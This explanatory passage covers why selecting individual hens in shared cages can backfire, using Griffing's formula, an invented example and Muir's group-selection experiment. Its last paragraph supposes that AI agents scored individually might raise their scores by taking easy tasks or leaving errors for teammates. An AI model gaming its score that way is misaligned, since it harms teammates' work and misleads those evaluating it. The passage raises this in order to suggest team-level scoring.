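Sometimes breeders measure the right trait, but on individual animals when they should measure it on the group. Egg producers keep hens in shared cages, where a hen can benefit from pecking her cage-mates or keeping them from food. A breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs may therefore be selecting the most aggressive ones.

Griffing showed in 1967 how this can make selection backfire. Let D be a hen's genetic effect on her own egg count and S her effect on each cage-mate's. In cages of n unrelated hens, selecting individuals changes the average egg count in proportion to

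var D + (n − 1) · cov(D, S)

In an invented example with nine hens per cage, var D is 1 and cov(D, S) is −0.15. Then var D + (n − 1)cov(D, S) is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so selecting the best layers lowers egg production. If the breeder selects whole cages instead, the response can't be negative, because it is proportional to the variance of D + (n − 1)S, a hen's total effect on the cage.

In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, Muir (1996) caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, about the same as among unselected hens in single cages. Over the experiment, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because hens lived longer.

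The experiment's main weakness is that the unselected hens lived alone. Without an unselected line in shared cages, the comparison can't show how much of the sudden drop in deaths came from genes and how much from better conditions that year.

A developer who selects AI agents for teamwork could face a similar problem if each agent has its own score. An agent might raise its score by taking the easy tasks or leaving errors for others to fix. Scoring whole teams on the finished work would reflect any harm to teammates' work, but it would need more runs because each team yields only one score.
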